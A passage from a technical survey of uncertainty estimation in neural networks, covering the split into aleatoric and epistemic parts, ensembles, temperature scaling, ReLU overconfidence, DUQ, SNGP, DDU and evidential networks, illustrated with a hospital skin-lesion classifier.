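| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in every row, so the total is the same. A biopsy result would almost settle which network was right in the second row, but would give very little evidence about that in the third.

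Houlsby and co-authors used mutual information in 2011 to choose training examples, and Yarin Gal's work in 2016 and 2017 popularised interpreting it as epistemic uncertainty. It is still a standard choice. The 2026 benchmark in *probly*, for example, uses this split for its ten-member ensembles.

### Variance for numerical predictions

In regression, each member outputs a mean μ_m and a variance σ_m². The law of total variance splits the variance of the combined prediction in the same way:

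Var(y) = (1/M) Σ_m σ_m² + (1/M) Σ_m (μ_m − μ̄)²

The average of the variances is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the means is the epistemic part. Suppose one network predicts a dose of 20 mg with a standard deviation of 1 mg, and another predicts 24 mg with a standard deviation of 3 mg. The aleatoric part is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, the epistemic part is 4, and the total is 9, which is a standard deviation of 3 mg. (The variances add up, but the standard deviations don't.)

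The aleatoric part depends on how well the networks have learned the variances they predict. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that the usual training loss gives less weight to examples with a large predicted variance, so regions that the network fits poorly get too little correction. Such a region can then keep a large variance, which the formula counts as aleatoric. *HybridFlow* (2025) compares this loss with a reweighted version on three regression datasets and reports that the aleatoric and epistemic parts were more tightly linked under the usual loss.

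### Conflict is not ignorance

Mutual information measures how much the members disagree, which is different from how little they have learned. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, consider a classifier with no training data, for which every chance of malignancy between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. All of its uncertainty ought to be epistemic, but the formulas give 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and only 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit when belief is split evenly between a chance of exactly 0 and a chance of exactly 1. That belief represents more knowledge than the untrained classifier's, because it rules out any ambiguity in the photograph.

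The aleatoric figure is an average over the networks that currently seem plausible, so it changes with the epistemic uncertainty. The 0.72 bits above are an average of entropies that range from 0 to 1 bit, and the true value could be anywhere in that range.

Wimmer and colleagues also question whether the epistemic and aleatoric parts should add up to the total. Before training, the total and the epistemic part should arguably both be at their maximum. If both maximums are 1 bit, the aleatoric part must be zero, even for an ambiguous photograph. They suggest that the total minus the epistemic part is at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

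Their experiments show the same kind of inconsistency. They trained a ten-member deep ensemble and a Laplace approximation on pictures of rectangles, then tested both on random polygons. The additional uncertainty was almost all epistemic for the Laplace approximation, but a mixture of epistemic and aleatoric for the ensemble.

Some of the objections are weaker. Wimmer and colleagues expect epistemic uncertainty to depend on how far apart the plausible predictions are, not on where they lie. Mutual information doesn't meet this condition. It is 0.03 bits when two members put the chance of malignancy at 0.4 and 0.6, and 0.06 bits when they put it at 0.75 and 0.95. But going from 0.75 to 0.95 cuts the chance of a benign lesion from one in four to one in twenty, so it seems reasonable to count the second pair as the larger disagreement. Wimmer and colleagues also state that mutual information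 can fail to rise when the belief spreads out around an unchanged average. I think the concavity of entropy rules this out, since spreading the belief leaves H(p̄) unchanged and lowers the average entropy.

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, treat the dependence on location as an advantage. The variance of a probability with mean μ is at most μ(1 − μ), so for a rare class it is small however much the networks disagree. They approximate mutual information by summing Var(p_k)/(2μ_k) over the classes, and dividing by μ_k offsets this limit. The separate terms also show which classes the disagreement involves. They tested this on 39,970 retinal photographs, where only some grades of diabetic eye disease need treatment. Deferring cases by the scores for the serious grades reduced their measure of missed serious disease by 34.7% compared with deferring by mutual information.

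The approximation is good when the members' predictions are close together. For the pair at 0.6 and 0.4, it gives 0.029 bits, which matches the exact value, but for the pair at 0.99 and 0.01, it gives 0.69 bits when the exact value is 0.92. Toure and Stephens propose a warning sign based on skewness, which would miss this case because two symmetric members have no skew.

### Comparing the members with one another

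Mutual information compares each member with the average prediction. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, object that the average may not match any plausible network. If the only plausible networks put the chance of malignancy at 0.99 and 0.01, the true chance is one of those two and can't be 0.5. They compare the members in pairs instead:

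K = (1/M²) Σ_i Σ_j KL(p_i ‖ p_j)

K is the mutual information plus the average divergence of p̄ from the members, so K is never smaller than the mutual information. The aleatoric part stays the same.

On ImageNet-O, a set of photographs of unfamiliar objects, K raised the AUROC for Monte Carlo dropout from 0.682 to 0.720. For an ensemble of different pre-trained networks, K raised it only from 0.717 to 0.718. On ImageNet-A, a set of ordinary photographs that classifiers often get wrong, the same ensemble did slightly worse with K, at 0.880 against 0.890.

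K's own weakness is that it has no upper limit. For the members at 0.99 and 0.01, it is 3.2 bits, even though the problem has only two classes. If the members move to 0.999 and 0.001, mutual information rises from 0.92 to 0.99 bits, but K rises to 5.0, and it goes to infinity as the smaller probability goes to zero. One member's tiny probability for one class can therefore dominate the score. Gillis and Trappenberg describe a remedy, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two predictions with their midpoint and can't exceed 1 bit. It again compares predictions with an average, but of only two members at a time. They don't claim that this divergence detects unfamiliar inputs better.

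The same group later tested a wider range of measures on ten-member ensembles in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024). They used 16 pairings of a familiar and an unfamiliar image set, and an epistemic measure was best at telling the two apart in only one pairing. Measures of total uncertainty did best on average. Epistemic measures had an advantage on moderately corrupted photographs, but not on severely corrupted ones.

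### Sets of distributions

A more radical response to Wimmer's example is to stop describing ignorance with a probability distribution. A uniform distribution over the chance of malignancy could mean that we know nothing about the chance, or that we know all values occur equally often. A credal set, which is a set of probability distributions with no weights attached, avoids this ambiguity. The set contains every chance of malignancy from 0 to 1 for the classifier with no training data, but might run from 0.28 to 0.32 for a well-trained one.

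One common summary of a credal set uses the highest entropy in the set as the total uncertainty, the lowest as the aleatoric part, and the difference between them as the epistemic part. For the untrained classifier these are 1 bit, 0 bits and 1 bit, so all the uncertainty is epistemic, as Wimmer and colleagues think it should be.

The result then depends heavily on the choice of set. If the members at 0.75 and 0.95 mark the ends of an interval, the epistemic part is 0.52 bits, compared with a mutual information of 0.06 bits. One outlying member can widen the interval, and adding members can never narrow it. Gillis and Trappenberg describe credal deep ensembles, whose members output intervals of probabilities. These ensembles detected unfamiliar inputs better than ordinary ones, but there have been few independent tests.

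### Can the two parts be separated in practice?

If the split works, the aleatoric and epistemic parts should respond to different things. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested twelve methods that produce a distribution of predictions for each input, and found that the two parts ranked images in nearly the same order. Rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. Between the two parts, it was 0.78 to 0.99 for every method on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve on CIFAR-10.

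Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also scarcer in ImageNet, so the networks have had less chance to learn them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the uncertainty of an ordinary network and a separately built score, the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training classes. The Mahalanobis score was unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed about an image, whereas almost all the other methods had a correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 with that disagreement. It was also the best at detecting corrupted images, but the researchers had fitted it to corruptions of the same strength, and it was no longer the best at the next level of strength.

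Results from applications vary as widely. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.91 for a network trained with variational inference. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025), which uses separate estimators for object tracking, reports a correlation of 0.048. A low correlation alone doesn't show that the estimates are right, because two columns of random numbers would also have a low correlation.

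A high correlation does not prove failure either. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) point out that if the ambiguous images really are the unfamiliar ones, two accurate estimates have to be correlated. They instead changed one source of uncertainty at a time. Shrinking the training set should raise only the epistemic estimate, and shuffling some of the training labels should raise only the aleatoric one. In each experiment, they measured how strongly each estimate correlated with the loss of accuracy. The absolute values of these correlations are shown below for a deep ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet.

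| Estimate | Experiment | Ideal | Entropy split | Pairwise KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Less data | 1 | 0.974 | 0.973 |
| Epistemic | Noisier labels | 0 | 0.015 | 0.687 |
| Aleatoric | Noisier labels | 1 | 0.999 | 0.987 |
| Aleatoric | Less data | 0 | 0.947 | 0.953 |

Mutual information rose with the lack of data but not with the label noise, as an epistemic measure should. Both factors affected pairwise KL and the aleatoric estimate, so more data may still help when the aleatoric estimate is high.

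The outcome depends on how the networks were trained. When de Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three networks for CIFAR-10 from the same pre-trained weights, both correlations that should have been zero exceeded 0.9. Mucsányi and colleagues used pre-trained networks for ImageNet, which may explain part of their result but can't explain all of it. They found equally high correlations on CIFAR-10, where, according to de Jong and colleagues, their networks were trained from scratch.

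These experiments all measure averages or rankings over a whole test set. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that good results of this kind might not carry over to individual inputs, so even the encouraging figures for mutual information don't show that the split is right at a particular x*.

### The label depends on the model

The difficulty arises partly because the same uncertainty can change category when the developer changes the model. Adding a feature, such as a biopsy result, can lower the aleatoric uncertainty. But *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that the same number of examples then has to cover a larger space, with more empty regions, so the epistemic uncertainty rises.

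The choice of model class has a similar effect. Suppose the right dose follows a curve as age increases, and the developer fits a straight line with a constant amount of noise. With unlimited data, the plausible lines coincide and the epistemic part goes to zero. The gap between the line and the curve is included in the noise estimate, so the formula counts it as aleatoric, although a more flexible model would remove it. Wimmer and colleagues saw something like this in their ensembles, where the aleatoric estimates fell considerably when each member had more capacity. De Jong and colleagues warn that strong regularisation can also cause epistemic uncertainty to appear as aleatoric.

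"Aleatoric" therefore means something like "more data of this kind won't help this model". *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) argues more generally that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what counts as knowledge.

### Reasons to keep the split

The split can help the hospital decide what to do next. A specialist may be able to identify a lesion that is clearly visible but unlike anything in the training set, whereas a photograph too blurred to show the lesion has to be retaken. Even a rough indication of which problem is more likely could save time.

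Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) also defend the formulas on theoretical grounds in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, deriving them from the choice of loss function. A logarithmic loss gives the entropy split, and a squared loss the variance split. With the Brier score, a squared loss for class probabilities, the members at 0.99 and 0.01 have a total uncertainty of 0.5, of which 0.48 is disagreement. On this view, the user should choose the measure that reflects how serious each kind of error is, and there's no need to argue about which measure of uncertainty is the true one. But their full decomposition has a third term, the gap between the model and reality, which nobody can calculate from the members' predictions. They also cite Sale and co-authors (2026), who attribute the failures to particular mathematical frameworks and defend the distinction itself.

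The most established use of mutual information is in active learning, where someone chooses which example to label next. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* offers an explanation of why it can work there despite being a poor estimate of how much uncertainty more data would eventually remove. The choice depends on how much a single label would reveal about the weights, and in simple simulations mutual information was a more accurate estimate of this short-run gain than of the long-run reduction in uncertainty. In the paper's active-learning tests, selecting examples by mutual information also produced better training data than selecting them by total entropy.

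Schweighofer and colleagues got less favourable results in 2024. On handwritten digits, mutual information and total entropy did equally well, and pairwise KL was among the worst measures. On pictures of clothing, mutual information did worse than both total entropy and the members' average entropy. Choosing digits at random beat every measure until the training set had about 100 examples, perhaps because disagreement between networks trained on so little data is a poor guide to which example to label next.

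## Reading uncertainty from one forward pass

Comparing ten networks takes about ten times as much computation as running one, which may take too long in a car or exceed what a phone can handle. Several methods therefore estimate uncertainty from one run of one network. Some use the network's ordinary scores, while others measure how unusual the input is for the network or train the network to output its uncertainty directly.

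### The largest probability

The simplest method is to use the largest softmax probability as the confidence. If the classifier gives "benign" a probability of 0.66, the uncertainty is 0.34. This needs no extra computation, and Gillis and Trappenberg use it as the baseline that other methods should beat.

Guo and colleagues' finding that these probabilities are often too high has a plausible explanation. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, proposed temperature scaling as a correction. It divides every score by the same positive number, T, before applying softmax:

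p_k = exp(s_k / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

Here is the effect on the scores 2, 1 and 0.1:

| Temperature | Scores after division | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4, 2, 0.2 | 0.86, 0.12, 0.02 |
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.1 | 0.66, 0.24, 0.10 |
| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.19 |

The order of the classes is the same in every row because dividing by a positive number and applying the exponential function both preserve order, and all the classes share a denominator. Temperature scaling therefore can't change the predicted class or the network's accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that it is the only linear way of rescaling the scores with this property. They also showed that raising T raises the entropy of the prediction.

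The developer chooses T after training by minimising the average −log p for the correct class on a separate set of labelled examples. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible method, which multiplies the scores by a whole matrix, raised the error to 25.5% because it had too many parameters for the number of examples. Temperature scaling can also fail. Mattei and Loureiro point out that if the network makes no mistakes on the separate examples, the best T is zero, which makes every prediction completely certain. This can easily happen when the set is small.

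Changing the temperature T can change which of two inputs looks more uncertain, even though it preserves the order of the classes for each input. Suppose a network gives one photograph scores of 3, 2 and −17, and another scores of 3, 1.2 and 1.2. At T = 1, their largest probabilities are 0.73 and 0.75, so the first photograph looks more uncertain. At T = 3, they are 0.58 and 0.48, so the second looks more uncertain. This reversal can't happen with only two classes. A hospital that sends its least confident cases to a specialist might therefore send different patients after rescaling.

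Temperature scaling also adds no information about x*, since T is the same for every input. It corrects the average confidence on inputs like those used to choose T, but it may leave the confidence on a photograph of a carpet far too high. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) compared the softmax entropies of five networks trained on the same toy data. The entropy was reliably high where the classes overlapped, but on unfamiliar inputs it was high for some networks and low for others.

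### Near certainty far from the data

For a large family of networks, it follows mathematically from the design that confidence is high on inputs far enough from the training data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks whose hidden units apply the function max(0, a), known as a rectified linear unit or ReLU. They proved that multiplying almost any input x by a large enough number brings the network's confidence in some class as close to 100% as one likes.

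The proof starts from the fact that each hidden unit either outputs zero or passes its input through unchanged. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network is a linear function plus a constant. These patterns divide the input space into a finite number of convex regions.

Now multiply x by a growing number α, so that the input moves outwards along a straight line. A straight line that leaves a convex region can't enter it again, so after a finite number of crossings it must stay in one region for good. In that region, the score for class k is

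s_k(αx) = α (v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k are fixed. Unless two classes tie for the largest value of v_k · x, the gap between the top score and every other score grows in proportion to α, and softmax turns this growing gap into a probability that approaches 1. For example, if there are two classes and the gap is 0.1α, the confidence is 73% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 100. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this. With T = 2, the network reaches the same confidence at α = 200.

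The theorem requires that no two classes have identical coefficients in the final region, which is very likely true of a trained network. A more important restriction is that real images have a limited range of pixel values, so they can't be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues tested whether the effect still matters by scaling up the pixel values of random noise images until the network was 99.9% confident. For a CIFAR-10 network, the median scaling factor was only 8.1. They then clipped the pixels to the valid range, and the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images.

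They also trained networks to give every class equal probability on noise, including noise altered to raise the confidence. This lowered the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on house numbers from 0.80 to 0.26, but its average on CIFAR-100 photographs stayed at 0.76. The theorem still applied after this training, as the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose to 45 but remained finite. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class to the network, which dominates the original classes far from the data.

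### A Bayesian last layer

Another remedy is to treat only the last layer's weights as uncertain. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, applied the Laplace approximation to this layer and left the earlier layers fixed. Let φ be the features, which are the numbers that enter the last layer. With two classes, the score has mean μᵀφ and variance φᵀΣφ, where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the last layer's weights. The probability of the first class is then approximately σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) and

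z = μᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ)

Far from the data, the features grow in proportion to α, so the numerator grows like α and the variance like α². The square root of the variance also grows like α, so the ratio approaches a constant and the confidence stops rising. Since z has the same sign as μᵀφ, the predicted class doesn't change.

However, the constant needn't be close to zero, so the theorem's upper bound on the confidence may be too high to be useful. If the mean score is 0.1α and its standard deviation is 0.2α, the confidence settles at about 69%. If the standard deviation is only 0.05α, it settles at 96%.

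In the two-class experiments, Kristiadi and colleagues tested networks on noise images multiplied by 100. An ordinary network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes was 98.9% confident on average, compared with 50.6% when its last layer was Bayesian. The theory covers only two classes, and results with ten classes were mixed. On noise multiplied by 2,000, a Bayesian last layer lowered the average confidence of a CIFAR-10 network from 98.7% to 17.4%, but it lowered that of a handwritten-digit network only from 100.0% to 99.9%. Applying a Laplace approximation to all layers of the digit network reduced its average confidence to 55.6%. The improvement was much smaller on realistic inputs, where the AUROC for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs rose from 0.958 to 0.964.

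These results depend on the prior variance. A larger variance lowers confidence far from the data, but also on ordinary inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the variance partly by looking at the network's predictions on noise, so the method had some help recognising unfamiliar inputs. A Bayesian last layer also treats the features as known exactly, so, like a sub-ensemble, it can't detect differences that the earlier layers miss.

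Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, removed the ceiling problem by adding a Gaussian process whose variance grows like α³. The standard deviation then grows faster than the score, so z goes to zero and the network becomes maximally uncertain far from the training data.

### DUQ: distance to the class centres

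Softmax has no way to express the answer "none of these". Deterministic uncertainty quantification, or DUQ, replaces softmax with a measure of how close the input is to each class. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, introduced it as follows:

1. The network turns x* into a list of features, f(x*).
2. A separate matrix W_c for each class c converts the features into a list of n numbers.
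3. The method compares this list with e_c, the centre of the class, and computes a similarity:

K_c = exp(−‖W_c f(x*) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

4. The prediction is the class with the largest K_c, and that value is the confidence.

The length scale, σ, controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. With σ = 0.1, an average squared difference of 0.001 gives a similarity of 0.95, while an average squared difference of 0.05 gives 0.08. An image of a carpet could be so far from both "benign" and "malignant" that its similarity to each is near zero.

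During training, the loss pulls each example towards the centre of its class, which is a running average of the examples in that class, and pushes it away from the other centres. The loss applies only to training examples, so it doesn't stop the network from also placing a carpet next to the centre for "benign". Van Amersfoort and colleagues call this feature collapse. The network maps dissimilar inputs to the same features, so no measure of distance between features can tell them apart.

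They give an example with two input variables, where the label depends almost entirely on the sign of the first and not at all on the second. In the training data, both variables are usually between −2 and 2. The input (1, 1000) is clearly unusual, but a network can classify the training data as well as possible while ignoring the second variable, and it would then treat (1, 1000) like (1, 0). This is a mistake if the second variable is a blood-test result, but probably not if it is the temperature on a distant planet.

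To discourage collapse, DUQ adds a penalty that keeps the sum of the similarities sensitive, but not too sensitive, to small changes in the input. With the penalty, the AUROC for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs rose from 0.861 to 0.927, compared with 0.906 for an ordinary network and 0.933 for an ensemble of five. The penalty also lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%, because the network had to represent differences that didn't help with classification. Van Amersfoort and colleagues describe their explanation of the penalty as speculative, because the penalty controls sensitivity in only one direction at each input and collapse remains possible in all the others.

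DUQ is about four times faster than an ensemble of five at test time, but the penalty makes it nearly as slow as the ensemble to train. One pass through the training data took 103 seconds for DUQ, 105 for the ensemble and 21 for a single ordinary network.

DUQ's score also doesn't separate the uncertainty of an ambiguous input from that of an unfamiliar one. An ambiguous lesion may lie halfway between the two centres, and similarity falls off so fast with distance that the lesion's similarity to both can be as low as a carpet's. The *probly* benchmark therefore treats DUQ's score as a measure of total uncertainty.

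### SNGP: a Gaussian process on top of the features

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) describes the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which changes two parts of the network. The hidden layers should preserve distances between inputs, and the output layer should use those distances to set its uncertainty.

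SNGP's output layer is a Gaussian process, whose variance at x* grows as the features of x* get further from those of the training data. Because an exact calculation would be too slow for large datasets, SNGP passes the features through a fixed set of random cosine functions, fits a linear layer to the results and applies a Laplace approximation to that layer. It then shrinks the scores where the variance is large, much as the formula for the Bayesian last layer does. But the cosine functions are bounded, so the scores can't grow without limit as they do in a ReLU network.

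To preserve distances, SNGP relies on residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input and output x + g(x). Suppose that g never stretches the distance between two inputs by more than a factor a, where a is below 1. The correction can then cancel at most a fraction a of the original distance, so at least 1 − a of it survives. *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025) gives the resulting limits for a network h with L − 1 blocks:

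(1 − a)^(L−1) ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + a)^(L−1) ‖x − x′‖

Spectral normalisation enforces the limit on g. After each training step, it estimates the largest factor by which a layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector, and scales the matrix down if that factor exceeds a chosen bound.

The lower limit rules out complete collapse, but it can be very weak. With ten blocks and a = 0.5, the distance between the features of two inputs could be anywhere from a thousandth to 58 times the distance between the inputs. If a is 1 or more, the lower limit disappears. Developers don't always keep a below 1. For example, the experiments in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* searched over bounds from 0.5 to 3.

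The inequality concerns distance between pixel values, which may not be the best distance to preserve. Moving a lesion slightly to one side can change many pixels without changing the diagnosis. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) instead uses a distance under which separate points differ in meaning. That distance would be more useful to a doctor, but spectral normalisation doesn't control it.

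*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) proves that a model must account for an input's distance from the training data to give the best worst-case uncertainty estimates. It also reports that SNGP beat other single-network methods on image and language tasks.

### DDU: the density of the features

Mukhoti and colleagues suspected that the well-behaved features were doing most of the work in DUQ and SNGP, and that the special output layers weren't needed. Their method, deep deterministic uncertainty or DDU, trains an ordinary softmax classifier with residual blocks and spectral normalisation. After training, it passes all the training examples through the network once more and computes the mean m_c and covariance S_c of the features in each class. The density at x* is

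q(f(x*)) = Σ_c π_c N(f(x*); m_c, S_c)

where π_c is the share of training examples in class c and N is a Gaussian density. A low density signals epistemic uncertainty. If the density is high enough, the softmax entropy serves as the aleatoric estimate. The hospital could therefore refer a carpet because its density is low, and an ambiguous lesion because its entropy is high.

Mukhoti and colleagues compared these methods on networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaging over 25 runs. The last two columns show how well each method distinguished ordinary test images from house numbers and from CIFAR-100 photographs.

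| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, softmax entropy | 96.0% | 0.944 | 0.894 |
| DUQ | 94.6% | 0.937 | 0.859 |
| SNGP | 96.0% | 0.940 | 0.911 |
| DDU | 96.0% | 0.979 | 0.913 |
| Ensemble of five, total entropy | 96.6% | 0.977 | 0.921 |

DDU, which uses one network, did about as well as the ensemble. DUQ did worse than the ordinary network, although it had done better in its own paper, which used a smaller network. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2022 study by Postels and colleagues which found that the reliability of such methods depends heavily on the architecture and training. A good result on one network is therefore weak evidence that the method will work well on another.

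A density is also harder to interpret than a probability because it has no natural scale, so the hospital would have to choose a threshold using its own data. Typical features also don't guarantee a correct answer. If a network relies only on colour, the features of a lesion with a suspicious outline may still fall in the middle of the benign cluster, and a single-pass method has no second network whose prediction might differ.

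### Recent evidence on feature collapse

Ordinary training tends to pull the features of each class together. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes the extreme case, known as neural collapse, in which the variation within each class vanishes and only the class centres remain. It reports that the loss of variety in the features is especially severe when all the training data come from a single domain. A classifier trained only on close-up photographs of skin might be an example.

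Neural collapse isn't the same as feature collapse. Tight clusters could make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect if those inputs fell outside them. In a test in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, two older network designs without residual blocks, trained on handwritten digits, gave overlapping densities to digits and pictures of clothing. The densities didn't overlap in a residual network with spectral normalisation.

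Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested the effect of tight clusters more directly by adding a loss that pulls each class's features towards their centre. On CIFAR-10, accuracy improved, but the average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs fell from 0.948 to 0.937. The drop is small, and the detector had trained on some of the house numbers, which were also one of its three test sets. The result suggests that tighter clusters hurt detection, but it is not enough on its own to establish it.

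*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* gives more relevant evidence on the remedy because it compares epistemic estimates with a reference value for each input. Spectral normalisation raised the correlation with this reference by 0.10 to 0.11 for four methods that read uncertainty from one network's features. This improvement is useful, but it may not come from preserving distances, because spectral normalisation also constrains the weights in general.

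In some settings, collapse could even help. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) shows that when a network learns a series of tasks, under idealised long training with a penalty on large weights, inputs from classes outside the current task all drift to the origin of the feature space, where the network gives every class the same probability. A carpet and a bicycle would then be hard to tell apart, but both would be easy to distinguish from a lesion. The result concerns the limit of training, so it doesn't guarantee this for a network that stops training earlier.

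Large pre-trained networks may suffer less from collapse, but developers sometimes assume this without checking. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) applies spectral normalisation only to the final layers added to a pre-trained image network. This limits how far those layers can stretch distances, but the guarantee against shrinking them depends on the assumption that the pre-trained part doesn't collapse.

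### Evidential networks

An evidential network outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities, usually a Dirichlet distribution. For C classes, this has C positive parameters, α_1 to α_C, and its density at a list of probabilities p is proportional to

p_1^(α_1 − 1) × … × p_C^(α_C − 1)

The average probability of class k is α_k/α_0, where α_0 is the sum of all the parameters. The larger α_0 is, the more tightly the distribution concentrates around this average. With parameters (1, 1), every chance of malignancy from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, which resembles the Swahili word example. With (100, 100), which resembles the coin example, the average is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is only 0.035.

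In evidential deep learning, which Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018, the network outputs an amount of evidence e_k ≥ 0 for each of C classes, which sets the Dirichlet parameters α_k = e_k + 1. The epistemic uncertainty is C/α_0, where α_0 is the sum of the α_k. It is 1 when there is no evidence and falls towards 0 as evidence accumulates. One forward pass therefore gives both a prediction and its epistemic uncertainty.

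This design doesn't force the evidence to be low for a carpet, and Gillis and Trappenberg report that basic evidential networks tend to be overconfident far from the data. Prior networks, also from 2018, address this by training the network to output a flat distribution for examples of unfamiliar inputs. This works only as well as those examples represent the unfamiliar inputs that later turn up. Posterior networks, from 2020, don't need such examples. They estimate the density of the training features in each class and make the evidence proportional to it, so the evidence falls towards zero where there are no data.

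### What the training labels can teach

The main objection to evidential networks is that the training loss does not train them to report the right amount of evidence. Labels can be used to judge a predicted probability, but not how certain the network should have been about it. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman made this argument in their 2022 paper *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*.

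Suppose that 30% of lesions with a certain appearance are malignant. If the loss depends only on the average prediction, the parameters (3, 7) and (300, 700) always receive the same loss, because both give an average prediction of 0.3 for malignant and 0.7 for benign. Training therefore doesn't favor either pair, although the second represents a hundred times as much support.

Many evidential methods instead average the loss over the Dirichlet distribution. With a logarithmic loss, the average is 0.664 for (3, 7) and 0.611 for (300, 700), so training favors the second. The loss would be even lower for (3,000, 7,000). It is lowest when the distribution puts all its weight on a single list of probabilities, which means zero epistemic uncertainty, however few examples the network has seen.

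Developers prevent this with a regulariser that pulls the output towards the flat distribution. The loss might be

E[−log p_y] + λ KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1))

where y is the label and λ sets the strength of the pull. If class k has true probability η_k at this input, the minimum is at α_k = 1 + η_k/λ. For the lesion above, λ = 0.1 gives (4, 8) and λ = 0.01 gives (31, 71). The number of training examples doesn't appear in the formula. By contrast, a Bayesian who started from the flat distribution would reach (4, 8) after seeing ten such lesions, three of them malignant, and (301, 701) after seeing a thousand in the same proportion. So the regulariser gives the evidence a definite value, but the developer has chosen that value in advance.

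In 2023, Bengs and his co-authors extended the argument to loss functions in general. They concluded that none seems to reward an honest report of epistemic uncertainty the way a proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities.

The evidence might still rank inputs usefully. The calculation above describes the ideal output at an input with plenty of data, but a real network has to extrapolate to unfamiliar inputs and may well output less evidence there. Shen and colleagues partly accept this in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024). They interpret evidential networks as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, and argue that any success on practical tasks comes despite the networks' poor estimates of epistemic uncertainty. They suggest adding uncertainty about the model itself, which improves the estimates but requires more computation.

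Another reply is to take the evidence from a source other than the labels, as posterior networks do. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) similarly combines an evidential network with spectral normalisation and a density fitted to its features after training. This answers Bengs and his co-authors better, because the density depends on where the training data lie. But it makes the estimate vulnerable to feature collapse. If the network gives a carpet the same features as a benign lesion, the carpet will receive just as much evidence.

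## Auditing a prediction after training

A hospital that buys a trained classifier can't control how it was trained, so it can't turn it into an ensemble or add spectral normalisation, but it can still assess whether to trust a particular prediction. The methods available depend on what the seller provides. Some need the weights and the training data, while others need only the predicted class and a set of labelled examples.

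An audit should also assess the prediction the hospital will use. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) points out that sampling many sets of weights doesn't quite do this, because the spread of the samples describes the uncertainty of their average, which usually differs from the original network's output. If the original network recommends 20 mg, and the sampled networks average 24 mg with a standard deviation of 1 mg, the small standard deviation doesn't show that the 20 mg recommendation is reliable.

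### Resampling without retraining

Schulam and Saria ask how much the prediction at x* would have changed if the network had learned from a different training set of the same kind. The classical method is the bootstrap. It draws n examples at random from the n training examples, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. It then trains a new model on the sample and repeats the process many times.

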